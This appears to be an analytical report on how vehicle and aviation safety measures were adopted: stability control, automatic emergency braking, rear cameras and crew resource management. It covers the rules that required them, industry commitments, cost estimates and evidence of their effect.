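NHTSA had been seeking a remedy for rollovers since the early 1990s. In 2001 it added a rollover rating to the crash-test results it publishes for buyers, and carmakers responded by building SUVs with a wider stance. This lowered the rollover rate of SUVs, but in 2004 rollovers still accounted for more than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupant deaths.

In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule on rollovers "consistent with stability enhancing technologies", with a proposal due by October 2006 and a final rule by April 2009. NHTSA's proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2006), appeared on September 18, about two weeks early. The final rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 126, came out on April 6, 2007, almost two years early.

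The stability control rule could have been delayed because NHTSA had no repeatable test for a car that runs wide in a turn, and developing one would have taken several more years of research. It did have a test for spinning, in which a machine swerves the car at 50 miles per hour, sharply enough to spin most cars without the system. One second after the steering returns to straight ahead, the car's rotation must have dropped to 35 percent of its peak or less, and after 1.75 seconds to 20 percent or less. NHTSA considered waiting for a test for running wide, or leaving that part out of the rule, but rejected both options on safety grounds. Instead, it defined the equipment that a car must have, borrowing from a definition published by the Society of Automotive Engineers. An incomplete specification for a crash dummy had blocked the airbag rule in 1972, but this time NHTSA could describe a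 working product because carmakers were already selling one, and it required little more than existing systems could do.

The agency predicted that stability control would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths and 156,000 to 238,000 injuries a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of the lives saved each year, because carmakers already planned to put the system in 71 percent of new vehicles and the rule raised that share to 100 percent. This split is uncertain because Congress had acted in 2005, and the carmakers' plans may already have allowed for a requirement.

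Adding stability control to a car that already had antilock brakes cost $111. Because carmakers already planned to fit antilock brakes to almost 93 percent of vehicles, the rule added an average of $58 per vehicle to their planned spending, or about $985 million a year. NHTSA calculated a cost of $180,000 to $330,000 for each life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life and discounting future benefits at 3 percent a year.

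NHTSA had proposed phasing in the requirement over three years, with 30, then 60, then 90 percent of new vehicles having to comply. After seeing the product plans of six carmakers, it raised these shares to 55, 75 and 95 percent, starting in September 2008. The full requirement took effect in September 2011. NHTSA let carmakers wait until the end of the phase-in to add the standardised warning lights and switches, because delaying the whole system for these would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

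The rule seems to have mattered more for cars than for light trucks and vans. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) shows that 69 percent of light trucks and vans of model year 2008 had the system, but only 25 percent of cars. By model year 2010, with the phase-in under way, 76 percent of cars had it.

### The European requirement

The European Union adopted its requirement in 2009, in Regulation 661/2009. Newly approved types of car had to have stability control from November 1, 2011, and all new cars from November 1, 2014. This three-year gap is a year longer than the two years SWOV describes as usual.

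Europe's mandate took full effect three years after the American one, although the system had caught on earlier in Germany and many European drivers had it years before most Americans did. A regulator has less reason to hurry when most buyers are already getting the device, so the dates of the mandates alone don't show how long drivers waited for it.

### Later checks of the benefit

The early studies relied heavily on luxury cars, whose drivers may differ from other drivers. As the system spread, researchers could test it on ordinary models. In 2011 NHTSA found that stability control reduced fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56 percent for cars and 74 percent for light trucks and vans. These reductions were somewhat smaller than Dang's figures for fatal rollovers.

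Estimates of the reduction in all fatal single-vehicle crashes have varied more. For cars, Dang estimated 36 percent. The agency later used 55 percent, then 37.8 percent in 2014. For light trucks and vans, the estimate went from 63 to 50 to 55.9 percent. Every estimate showed a benefit, but a planner who relied on any one of them could have been wrong by a third or more.

In *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, including non-fatal ones, to compare 122 models before and after they gained the system. After adjustment for travel speed and vehicle type, stability control reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 16 to 67 percent, and police had not recorded the speed of about half the vehicles.

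NHTSA estimates that stability control saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and 7,024 from 2011 through 2015. The agency calculates this from the deaths that still occurred. If stability control prevents a share *E* of deaths, the *F* deaths that remain are a share 1 − *E* of those that would have occurred without it, so it saved *F* × *E* / (1 − *E*) lives. In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars with stability control as standard. With *E* at 0.378, this gives 857 lives saved in cars, and the same calculation for light trucks and vans gives 1,091.

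These numbers look low beside the prediction of 5,300 to 9,600 lives saved. About half of registered vehicles had the system by then, so even the lower prediction would imply some 2,600. But the estimate excludes all models on which the system was optional, as well as collisions between vehicles. There were also fewer deaths to prevent, because occupant deaths had fallen by roughly a third since 2004. The prediction was probably somewhat high, but it is hard to tell by how much. The estimate is not an independent test of the prediction, because it assumes how effective the system is.

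The most thorough criticism comes from af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*. They combined the published studies and found average reductions of 38 to 75 percent for the main types of crash, but the results varied with the method. They suspect that the studies overstate the benefit, because careful drivers may be more likely to choose cars with the system, and because short studies would miss any extra risks that drivers may take once they are used to it. The choice of control crashes also affects the estimated benefit.

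Comparing the same model before and after the system became standard reduces the bias that arises if careful drivers are more likely to buy cars with it. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn are right that this doesn't remove the bias, since the change may attract different customers. But such differences probably don't explain the whole effect, because careful driving should reduce many kinds of crash, and the large reductions are in rollovers and crashes off the road. The criticism gives good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but little reason to doubt that the system saves many lives.

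### Why stability control moved faster than airbags

Good statistics helped NHTSA make the case for requiring electronic stability control in 2007, because it could point to crashes that had already happened. When it withdrew the passive-restraint rule in 1981, it was arguing about how many people would disconnect belts that carmakers had not yet installed. But strong evidence had not led quickly to seat belt laws, since the first state law requiring people to wear them came 17 years after Volvo's study.

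Stability control also works without any action by the driver. Manufacturers may provide an off switch, but the system generally has to come back on the next time the engine starts. This explains why drivers did not resist it as they had resisted seat belts and the ignition interlock, but not why its history differed from that of airbags, which also require no action by the driver.

Cost explains more. In 1971, Ford expected front airbags to cost $100, or about $480 in 2005 dollars, more than four times the price of adding stability control to a car with antilock brakes. NHTSA's estimate was half of Ford's, but still about twice the price of adding stability control. Carmakers were also already fitting antilock brakes for other reasons, so they had paid for most of the hardware that stability control needed.

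The biggest difference between the 1977 airbag mandate and the 2007 stability control rule was probably that carmakers already planned to fit stability control to most of their vehicles. General Motors had stopped selling airbags by the time of the 1977 mandate, so that rule would have forced every company to start production. Companies that already fitted stability control had little to lose from a rule that made their competitors do the same.

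This made the last stages quick, but the earlier ones were slow. The first published study of crashes came eight years after the first sale. That delay was hard to avoid with this method, because researchers had to wait until enough cars with the system had crashed. In model year 2003, six years after stability control reached the United States, fewer than one in ten new vehicles had it. If carmakers had put it into ordinary cars sooner, the evidence for a rule would have come sooner.

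## Automatic emergency braking and rear cameras: ratings, promises and rules

A new safety device usually spends years on expensive models before it reaches ordinary cars, as stability control did. Regulators and insurers can try to shorten that stage by rating cars on safety, so that buyers see which models do badly, or by persuading carmakers to promise the device by a certain date. If that fails, Congress or NHTSA can require it. American carmakers have faced all three kinds of pressure over automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it is about to hit something. Rear cameras, which show what is behind a reversing car, reached every new car through a law that took ten years to carry out.

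### How a car brakes by itself

An AEB system uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to an obstacle ahead and how fast the car is closing on it. When a crash looks imminent, the system warns the driver with a sound and a light. It applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

Automatic emergency braking is much harder at higher speeds. A car's stopping distance is *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 8 metres from 25 miles per hour and about 31 metres from 50. To avoid a stationary car, the system must start braking 0.7 seconds before the expected impact at 25 miles per hour and 1.4 seconds before it at 50. The earlier the system has to brake, the more likely it is that the driver was about to brake or steer anyway.

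Pedestrians are harder to detect than cars because they reflect radar weakly and can change direction in a single step. Early systems therefore relied heavily on cameras to recognise them, but at night cameras pick up little outside the headlight beams. This made the systems weakest in the dark, when 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

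### What the insurers found

Systems that only warn the driver reached the US market in model year 2000, according to Highway Loss Data Institute records. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) followed in 2006, and a version that detects pedestrians arrived in 2011.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published the best-known study of rear-end crashes in 2017. She used police reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014 to count how often insured cars ran into the vehicle ahead. Because many carmakers sold the systems as options, she could compare cars that had them with cars of the same model that did not. Warnings alone cut these crashes by 27 percent, and warnings with AEB cut them by 50 percent. Two Volvo models had a low-speed system as standard, so she compared them with similar luxury cars from other makers and found a reduction of 43 percent. Crashes with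 injuries fell by 20 percent with warnings alone and by 56 percent with warnings and AEB.

As with stability control, careful drivers may have been more likely to buy the system. But that would hardly explain why AEB with a warning did so much better than a warning alone.

The effect on insurance claims is smaller. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports a March 2026 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute in which cars with AEB had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Such claims also cover many crashes that AEB is not designed to prevent. Cars with AEB and several other aids, such as lane departure prevention and automatic braking in reverse, had up to 39 percent fewer claims.

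IIHS estimated in 2022 that AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent, but it found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night. Axios reports that tests by the motoring organisation AAA suggest the systems had improved at night by 2025, although their effectiveness still varied a lot between models.

### What ratings can do

NHTSA tests new cars and publishes the results in its New Car Assessment Program. The program began recommending collision warnings in model year 2011 and AEB in model year 2018. IIHS runs its own tests, and carmakers advertise good results in both.

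Carmakers seem to respond to ratings faster than they used to. According to IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), the share of models rated good rose by an average of 2 percentage points a year in its oldest frontal crash test, from 1995, and by 6 points a year in a newer one, from 2012. Matt Moore of the Highway Loss Data Institute attributes the change to the growing value of ratings in marketing. That is plausible, but comparing two different tests can't rule out other causes, such as better design tools.

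The spread of pedestrian detection may be better evidence. No US rule or industry promise required it between 2016 and 2023, but the share of model lines with pedestrian AEB as standard rose from 3 percent to 77 percent over that period. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added a night-time version. Cheaper cameras and shared hardware must also have helped, because a car that already brakes for other cars needs little more equipment to brake for people.

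Safety ratings tend not to bring a feature to every new vehicle. NHTSA observed that only about 70 percent of new vehicles had stability control or rear cameras while its ratings programme included them. For AEB, about 65 percent of model year 2022 vehicles met the programme's test for braking behind another car. The agency also doubted that buyers would choose cars for pedestrian AEB as readily, since it protects people outside the car.

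Carmakers can lobby against stricter ratings as well as stricter rules. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian AEB and other features to its ratings, but in 2025 it postponed the change after carmakers asked for more time. The new ratings began with model year 2027.

### The 2016 commitment

In March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers, which together sold more than 99 percent of new light vehicles in the United States, had promised to make AEB standard. NHTSA estimated that the promise would achieve this three years sooner than a rule could. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each company would fit AEB to at least 95 percent of its vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and to at least 95 percent of those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

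The carmakers kept their promise. All 20 met the first target, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, was the last to meet the second target. It fitted AEB to all its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds in the production year that ended in August 2026.

But the commitment set a modest standard for automatic braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. It did not have to prevent the crash or detect pedestrians. NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur at speeds above 25 miles per hour, which the commitment did not cover.

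### The 2024 rule and its moving deadline

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule requiring AEB on all new passenger vehicles. The agency proposed the rule in June 2023 and issued it as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in April 2024. It expected the rule to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year.

The rule requires far more of the system than the commitment did. In track tests, a car must avoid touching the vehicle in front from speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. The fastest tests simulate a driver who brakes too lightly, and tests in which the driver doesn't brake at all go up to 50. The car must also avoid a pedestrian mannequin, in daylight and in darkness. Outside the test speeds, it must still brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. Two other tests check that it doesn't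 brake hard without cause, for example when it drives between two parked cars.

The European Union acted earlier but set a less strict requirement. Its Regulation 2019/2144 relies on a United Nations standard that allows a car to hit the obstacle at higher test speeds if it has slowed down enough.

| | Commitment of 2016 | European Union | US rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down somewhat, in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid a stationary car from up to about 25 mph, slow down from up to 37 mph | Avoid contact from up to 62 mph |
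| Pedestrians | Not covered | Tests in daylight | Tests in daylight and darkness |
| New models | No separate date | July 2022, pedestrians July 2024 | No separate date |
| All new cars | 95% by 2023, heavier vehicles by 2026 | July 2024, pedestrians July 2026 | September 2029 (NHTSA has proposed 2031) |

American carmakers would have preferred the European approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most of them, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the no-contact requirement. Toyota and Volkswagen filed their own petitions (NHTSA, 2025). In November 2024 the agency granted some requests but left the rule largely unchanged.

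The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued on January 17, 2025, three days before a new administration took office. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) argued that the standard was "practically impossible with available technology" and that only one car in NHTSA's own tests had met it. NHTSA had written that many model-year 2019 and 2020 cars repeatedly avoided a collision, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. Both statements can be true, because a car can pass many individual tests and still fail the full set.

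The court has not ruled on the lawsuit. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the Department of Transportation asked the court in February 2025 to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule. The court agreed four days later, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the new administration's freeze on regulations had delayed the November amendments until March 20, 2025, but the 2029 deadline stayed in place.

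On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles. The public has 60 days to comment, and 2029 remains the legal deadline until the agency issues a final decision, although the title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is settled. NHTSA's reason is that model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It is also asking whether the rule is practicable and how often it would cause unnecessary braking, so the requirements themselves could change.

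Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90 percent figure is weak support, because much of that equipment was designed for a far easier test. The argument about preparation time is stronger. Carmakers have known since 2024 what the tests require, and IIHS reports that they responded well to a tougher test it introduced that year, with higher speeds and with motorcycles and semitrailers as targets. If carmakers made no improvements before the new deadline, the two-year delay would lead to about 720 deaths, at 362 a year. The actual number should be lower, since many systems are still improving.

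### Did the commitment speed up AEB or delay the rule?

AEB was standard on 6 percent of new model lines in 2015, the year before the carmakers' commitment, and on 78 percent in 2023. Carmakers credit the commitment for the increase. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also cites an IIHS forecast that the commitment would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Any such forecast depends on a guess about how quickly AEB would have spread without the commitment.

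Lane departure warning offers a rough comparison, because it was about as common at the start and carmakers had made no similar promise about it. These are the Highway Loss Data Institute's figures for new model lines:

| Feature | Early year | Standard | Optional | Standard in 2023 | Optional in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 2015 | 6% | 33% | 78% | 10% |
| Lane departure warning | 2014 | 2% | 32% | 65% | 23% |

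By 2023 AEB and lane warnings were each available on 88 percent of model lines, but AEB was more often standard, by 13 percentage points. This suggests that AEB was already spreading to most models and that the commitment mainly turned an option into standard equipment. That still matters, because many buyers don't order options. The comparison may understate the commitment's effect, because a carmaker that installed a camera for AEB could cheaply use it for lane warnings too.

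The carmakers' commitment gave NHTSA a reason not to write a rule. In January 2016 two consumer groups and Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, petitioned it to require AEB. NHTSA turned them down a year later, citing its ratings and the commitment. It did not begin serious work on a rule until Congress acted.

An earlier rule would probably have been weaker, however. NHTSA says the technology is much more mature now than it was in 2016, so a rule from that time might have looked like the European standard. It might not have appeared at all, because the administration that took office in January 2017 told agencies to remove two regulations for every new one. Because of the commitment, Americans probably got basic AEB somewhat sooner and a requirement for good AEB somewhat later.

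IIHS, which helped to negotiate the commitment, considers it a success, and its president, David Harkey, says the carmakers "deserve credit". Consumer groups put more weight on the differences in quality that remained. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argues that drivers should be able to trust any AEB system at various speeds and at night, and that only minimum standards can ensure this. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the commitment was effective at getting AEB into cars but had no means of improving it once the carmakers had met the terms.

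### Rear cameras: a law that missed its deadline

Rear cameras became available in the United States in model year 2002. They are meant to prevent *backover crashes*, in which a reversing vehicle hits a person behind it. Many of these crashes happen in driveways and never enter the national crash records, so the number of victims was uncertain for years. NHTSA's *Vehicle Backover Avoidance Technology Study*, an early report to Congress, estimated at least 183 deaths a year. The agency later raised its estimate to 267, of which 210 involved light vehicles. Nearly a third of those killed by light vehicles were children under five, and the driver was often a parent or another relative.

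Congress passed a law named after one of these children, Cameron Gulbransen, and President George W. Bush signed it in February 2008. The law required NHTSA to issue a rule within three years that would let drivers see what was behind them, and it gave carmakers up to four more years to comply.

NHTSA was nearly on time at first. In December 2010 it proposed phasing in the requirement, with 10 percent of new vehicles complying by September 2012, 40 percent by September 2013 and all by September 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The department then postponed the final rule several times, and in 2013 Cameron's father and several safety groups sued to force a decision. NHTSA issued the rule on March 31, 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case.

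The final phase-in kept the proposal's shares, but it started in May 2016 and reached 100 percent in May 2018, almost four years later than planned. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) explains that the agency gave carmakers the longest period the law allowed. It also let them wait until 2018 to meet detailed requirements, such as image size and durability, so that they could first put existing cameras into more vehicles.

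Cost was the main difficulty. A camera cost about $44 in a car with a suitable screen and up to $142 in a car without one. NHTSA estimated total costs of $546 million to $620 million a year and benefits of $265 million to $396 million. The cost per life saved, again counting injuries, was $15.9 million to $26.3 million, dozens of times the figure for stability control. An agency that had to show that benefits justified costs would probably never have issued this rule without an order from Congress.

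NHTSA looked for cheaper alternatives to cameras. Drivers who had only a warning sound from parking sensors tended to ignore it, or paused briefly and then kept reversing. Extra mirrors gave a small, distorted image and did not help drivers avoid obstacles. The research supported cameras, but much of it was complete by the agency's 2010 proposal, so it explains little of the later delay.

While the rule was pending, NHTSA added rear cameras to its ratings programme. It said this would give carmakers recognition sooner for fitting cameras but would not replace the rule. By 2014, it expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras in 2018 even without a requirement. Some of that growth may have come from carmakers preparing for the law. If that explained half of the recent increase, the market alone would have reached 59 percent. NHTSA thought 73 percent more likely and estimated that the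 rule would save 13 to 15 lives a year, out of 58 to 69 saved by rear cameras as a whole.

Those predictions now look too low. The agency had expected cameras to prevent 28 to 33 percent of backover crashes. In a new evaluation, it estimated that they reduced backover crashes involving pedestrians by 65.2 percent, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New Study from NHTSA on Rearview Image Requirements* (2026). If NHTSA had used that figure in 2014, the estimated benefits would have come close to the costs. The agency had assumed that cameras would save 13 to 15 lives a year. At that rate, moving full compliance from September 2014 to May 2018 led to about 50 deaths, or more than 100 if cameras prevent twice as many as the agency assumed.

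Before the law required rear cameras, carmakers typically offered them only on the more expensive versions of a model, according to Automotive Fleet. The law brought cameras to buyers of the cheaper versions, whom ratings and market demand had been slowest to reach.

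## Crew resource management: from NASA research to required training

Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews to share information, divide the work and question each other's decisions. An airline can adopt it without buying or altering aircraft, whereas airbags, stability control and rear cameras reached most drivers only as new cars replaced old ones. The idea got its name at a 1979 workshop, but US airlines did not have to train all their pilots in it until 1998, and charter operators did not have to until 2013.

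### Accidents in aircraft that could still fly

Until the late 1970s, airlines mainly taught their crews the physical skills of flying. Cliff Lawson, a training coordinator at United Airlines, recalls in NASA's *Airline Crew Training* that teamwork training was "almost unheard of". The industry then began to notice that the vast majority of accidents happened to airplanes that could still fly. In December 1972, for example, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed, killing 101 people, after its crew became absorbed in a faulty landing gear indicator and did not notice the plane descending.

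NASA, the US space agency, also does aviation research. A review of jet airliner accidents worldwide from 1968 to 1976 found more than 60 in which poor teamwork contributed significantly. An airliner has more than one pilot partly so that one can catch another's mistakes. This safeguard failed when captains ignored warnings or when crew members didn't speak up about a problem they knew about.

Accident records show only the crews that failed, so NASA also studied crews in a simulator. *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (Smith, 1979) reported the results of this work, usually called the Ruffell Smith study after the author's full surname. Crews flew a complete simulated airline flight at one of two levels of workload while researchers recorded their actions, their heart rates and the basic state of the aircraft. Crews made more errors on average when the workload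 was higher, but the number varied greatly between crews. The increase in errors was unrelated to the rise in heart rate. The speed and order of crews' decisions also varied, and seemed to depend on how well the captain managed the people and information on the flight deck. The study did not test training, but it suggested what training should cover.

### The Portland crash

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a loud thump and the aircraft swung briefly to the right. A corroded part had come apart, which let the right gear drop freely and disabled a switch for the cockpit lights that confirm the gear is locked. The flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed both main gears down and locked. United's manual allowed the captain to land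 on that evidence. Instead, he circled for about an hour while the crew discussed the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

The aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when it began circling and burned about 220 pounds a minute, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*. That was enough for 60 minutes. The instruments showed the fuel remaining and the rate of use, but nobody in the cockpit worked out the time left.

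At about 5:49 p.m. the crew noted that 5,000 pounds of fuel remained, enough for 23 minutes. Soon afterwards the captain asked the flight engineer for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds left. The engineer replied that this was not enough and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". He then gave the captain the figures.

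The captain later sent the flight engineer to see how the cabin preparations were going. When the engineer came back, he reported that they had about 3,000 pounds of fuel "and that's it". The captain acknowledged the report and explained what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport and heading away from it. It was about 17 miles out when the first engine failed shortly after 6:06. When the first officer said they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. All four engines had stopped by about 6:13, and the aircraft crashed into a wooded suburb about six miles from the airport. Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died.

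The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) named the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's remarks as the probable cause. The other two crew members contributed by failing either to grasp how serious the situation was or to get their concern across to him. The board noted that a captain's stature can put subtle pressure on a crew to go along with his thinking. It recommended that the FAA tell its inspectors to urge, but not require, airlines to train crews in managing the flight deck, emphasizing "participative management" for captains and assertiveness for other crew members.

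### What crews learn

NASA held a workshop, *Resource Management on the Flightdeck*, for airlines and government agencies in 1979. The research presented there traced the human errors in most crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm report in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that many of the airlines left committed to developing new training. They also write that the Dutch airline KLM had already begun human factors training in the late 1970s, based on research that Elwin Edwards published in 1972.

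The training covers setting priorities, dividing the workload, avoiding distractions and speaking up. Captains learn to lead firmly while encouraging others to contribute and criticise. In the exchange about the fifteen minutes at Portland, the engineer's warning was correct, but the NTSB criticised him for not making sure the captain understood how soon the fuel would run out. A trained engineer might have said that the engines would stop in about twenty minutes and that they needed to turn toward the airport now, and repeated it until the captain answered. A trained captain would have put someone in charge of watching the fuel and set a deadline for starting the approach.

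Helmreich and his co-authors, psychologists at the University of Texas, later described the training as three defences against error. In their example, a pilot enters a wrong position into the flight computer, a mistake that could steer the aircraft into a mountain. A careful briefing can prevent the mistake, and a colleague who cross-checks the entry can catch it before it takes effect. If both fail, a crew that keeps monitoring its position still has time to correct the course.

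### From "charm school" to the simulator

United started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981, two years after the workshop. It hired consultants who trained corporate managers, and modelled its course on a management seminar called the Managerial Grid. Pilots attended intensive seminars where they diagnosed their own management style. USAir had begun its own programme in 1979, according to Sellards's *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*.

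Many early courses relied on psychological testing and on games that had nothing to do with flying. In one popular game, Lost on the Moon, participants ranked supplies by their usefulness for survival. The courses recommended general ways of dealing with people but did not clearly define how to behave in a cockpit. Most pilots accepted the courses, but some dismissed them as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

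NASA and the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command held a second workshop in San Francisco in May 1986 (proceedings in NASA's *Cockpit resource management training*, 1987). By then a growing number of airlines around the world had programmes. The workshop's working groups expected separate courses to disappear eventually as the ideas became part of all flight training. Newer courses, such as Delta's, dealt with briefings, stress and decisions in flight. The name changed from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management as the emphasis moved from the individual pilot's style to the group. Pilots liked these courses better than the earlier ones, though some still complained of "psycho-babble" and objected to words like "synergy".

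Simulators made the training more concrete. In *line-oriented flight training*, a crew flies an entire simulated trip in real time while instructors introduce emergencies that require teamwork. The crew then watches a video of the session and critiques its own performance. Lawson considered this one of the most valuable parts of the training because it showed pilots how their manner affected the rest of the crew.

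In 1990 the FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, which lets an airline design its own training. In exchange, the airline must teach CRM to all its flight crews, include simulator sessions of this kind and formally evaluate crews in them. The programme is voluntary, and the larger airlines were the first to join.

### The rule for airlines

Another crash, of a Northwest Airlines jet in August 1987, had already increased the pressure for a mandate. It killed 156 people. Both pilots' last CRM training was three and a half hours of general classroom instruction in 1983. In their most recent simulator sessions they had trained individually rather than as a crew. The NTSB issued a recommendation on CRM training in June 1988.

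The FAA published guidance on crew resource management training in an advisory circular, which is not binding on airlines. The circular described three parts: an introductory course, practice with feedback, and reinforcement throughout an employee's career. The agency proposed making the training mandatory in December 1994 and issued the final rule, *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995), a year later. The rule also covered commuter airlines whose aircraft needed two pilots or had at least ten passenger seats.

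| Event | Year | Years since the 1979 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| United's course | 1981 | 2 |
| FAA's voluntary programme | 1990 | 11 |
| Rule for airlines | 1995 | 16 |
| Deadline for airline pilots and flight engineers | 1998 | 19 |
| Deadline for flight attendants and dispatchers | 1999 | 20 |
| Rule for charter operators | 2011 | 32 |
| Deadline for charter operators | 2013 | 34 |

The airlines had until March 19, 1998, to train more than 76,000 pilots and flight engineers, and another year to train more than 84,000 flight attendants and dispatchers. Flight attendants' unions wanted each deadline a year sooner, and the University of Texas psychology department also called the periods too long. The FAA replied that shorter deadlines would force airlines to train people outside their regular refresher courses, which could be very expensive for some. Full compliance took more than two years,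 even though there was no hardware to install.

The FAA had also proposed a minimum number of training hours. United objected that no training professional judges a programme by its hours, and the agency dropped the minimum. Instead, it would approve each airline's course based on how well the course met its objectives. The most effective existing programmes gave pilots about 12 hours of initial training and 4 hours in each refresher.

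The 1995 rule left most of the course content to the airlines, and a rule that flexible could probably have been issued several years earlier. Waiting did have some advantages, because a detailed mandate in 1981 might have kept airlines teaching courses built around personality tests and games about surviving on the moon.

The FAA's totals made the economic case for the rule look stronger than it was. The agency put the cost at $253 million over ten years and the benefits at $579 million, but the benefits figure counted the prevention of every accident in which poor crew coordination was a probable cause. Most of the cost, about $230 million, came from CRM training at the larger airlines, where the training would have to prevent more than 75 percent of such accidents to pay for itself. At commuter airlines, preventing 4 percent would be enough. The FAA did not claim that the training would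 prevent all such accidents, and it did not estimate how many it would prevent.

### Fifteen more years for charter operators

The 1995 rule left out operators that fly on demand, such as charter companies. In October 2002 a chartered King Air crashed at Eveleth, Minnesota. In December 2003 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require CRM training for charter flights with two pilots.

NTSB's *Improve Crew Resource Management* records how the FAA's schedule for a CRM rule slipped. In 2004 the FAA planned to propose the rule in fiscal year 2005, as part of a broad revision of its charter regulations. In 2006 it expected to propose it by mid-2007. It separated CRM from the larger revision only in 2008, after that project had caused long delays. The FAA published the proposal in May 2009 and the final rule in January 2011, with a compliance deadline of March 22, 2013.

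The FAA had reviewed 268 accidents from about 1998 to 2008 among the operators the new rule would cover, according to its notice in the Federal Register. It tied 24 of them directly to poor crew management, and 14 of those were on single-pilot flights. The 24 accidents killed 83 people and seriously injured 12. The agency therefore went further than the NTSB had asked and included single-pilot flights, except at companies with only one pilot. A pilot flying alone still has to talk to controllers, manage fatigue and decide when to turn back.

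The early delays seem to have come mainly from bundling a simple requirement with a much larger revision. Neither cost nor opposition explains why more than nine years passed between the recommendation and the deadline. All seven public comments were broadly supportive. The FAA estimated the total cost at $12.7 million over ten years, which would have been justified by preventing two deaths and one serious injury in that time.

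The FAA suggested that the training might have prevented about 21 deaths in the eleven years it examined. It issued the proposal at least three and a half years later than it first planned. At almost two deaths a year, that delay would have led to about seven deaths.

### Judging a practice when accidents are rare

Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted that people had been asking whether the training works ever since the 1979 workshop. There are too few accidents to answer this by comparing accident rates before and after the training.

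Suppose that airlines fly equally often in two periods, with *a* accidents in the first and *b* in the second. Chance alone typically makes the counts differ by about √(*a* + *b*), so a drop is convincing only if it is about twice as large:

*a* − *b* ≥ 2√(*a* + *b*)

The FAA counted 17 accidents at the larger airlines from 1984 through 1993 in which crew coordination was a probable cause. If training prevented a quarter of such accidents, there would be about 13 in the next ten years. That drop of 4 is smaller than the 5.5 by which the two counts would typically differ by chance. To detect an effect of this size, researchers would need about 112 accidents before the training and 84 after it, because the drop of 28 would then be twice the typical chance difference of 14 (√196). At 17 accidents per decade, it would take 66 years to reach 112, and the period after the training would have to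 be just as long.

The FAA tried such a comparison for its 2011 rule. It compared the larger airlines' accidents with causes relevant to CRM from 1988 through 1997 with those from 1998 through 2007, dividing the periods close to the deadline for training pilots. The rate of all such accidents fell by 12 percent and the rate of fatal ones by 25 percent, but the agency acknowledged that neither change was statistically significant.

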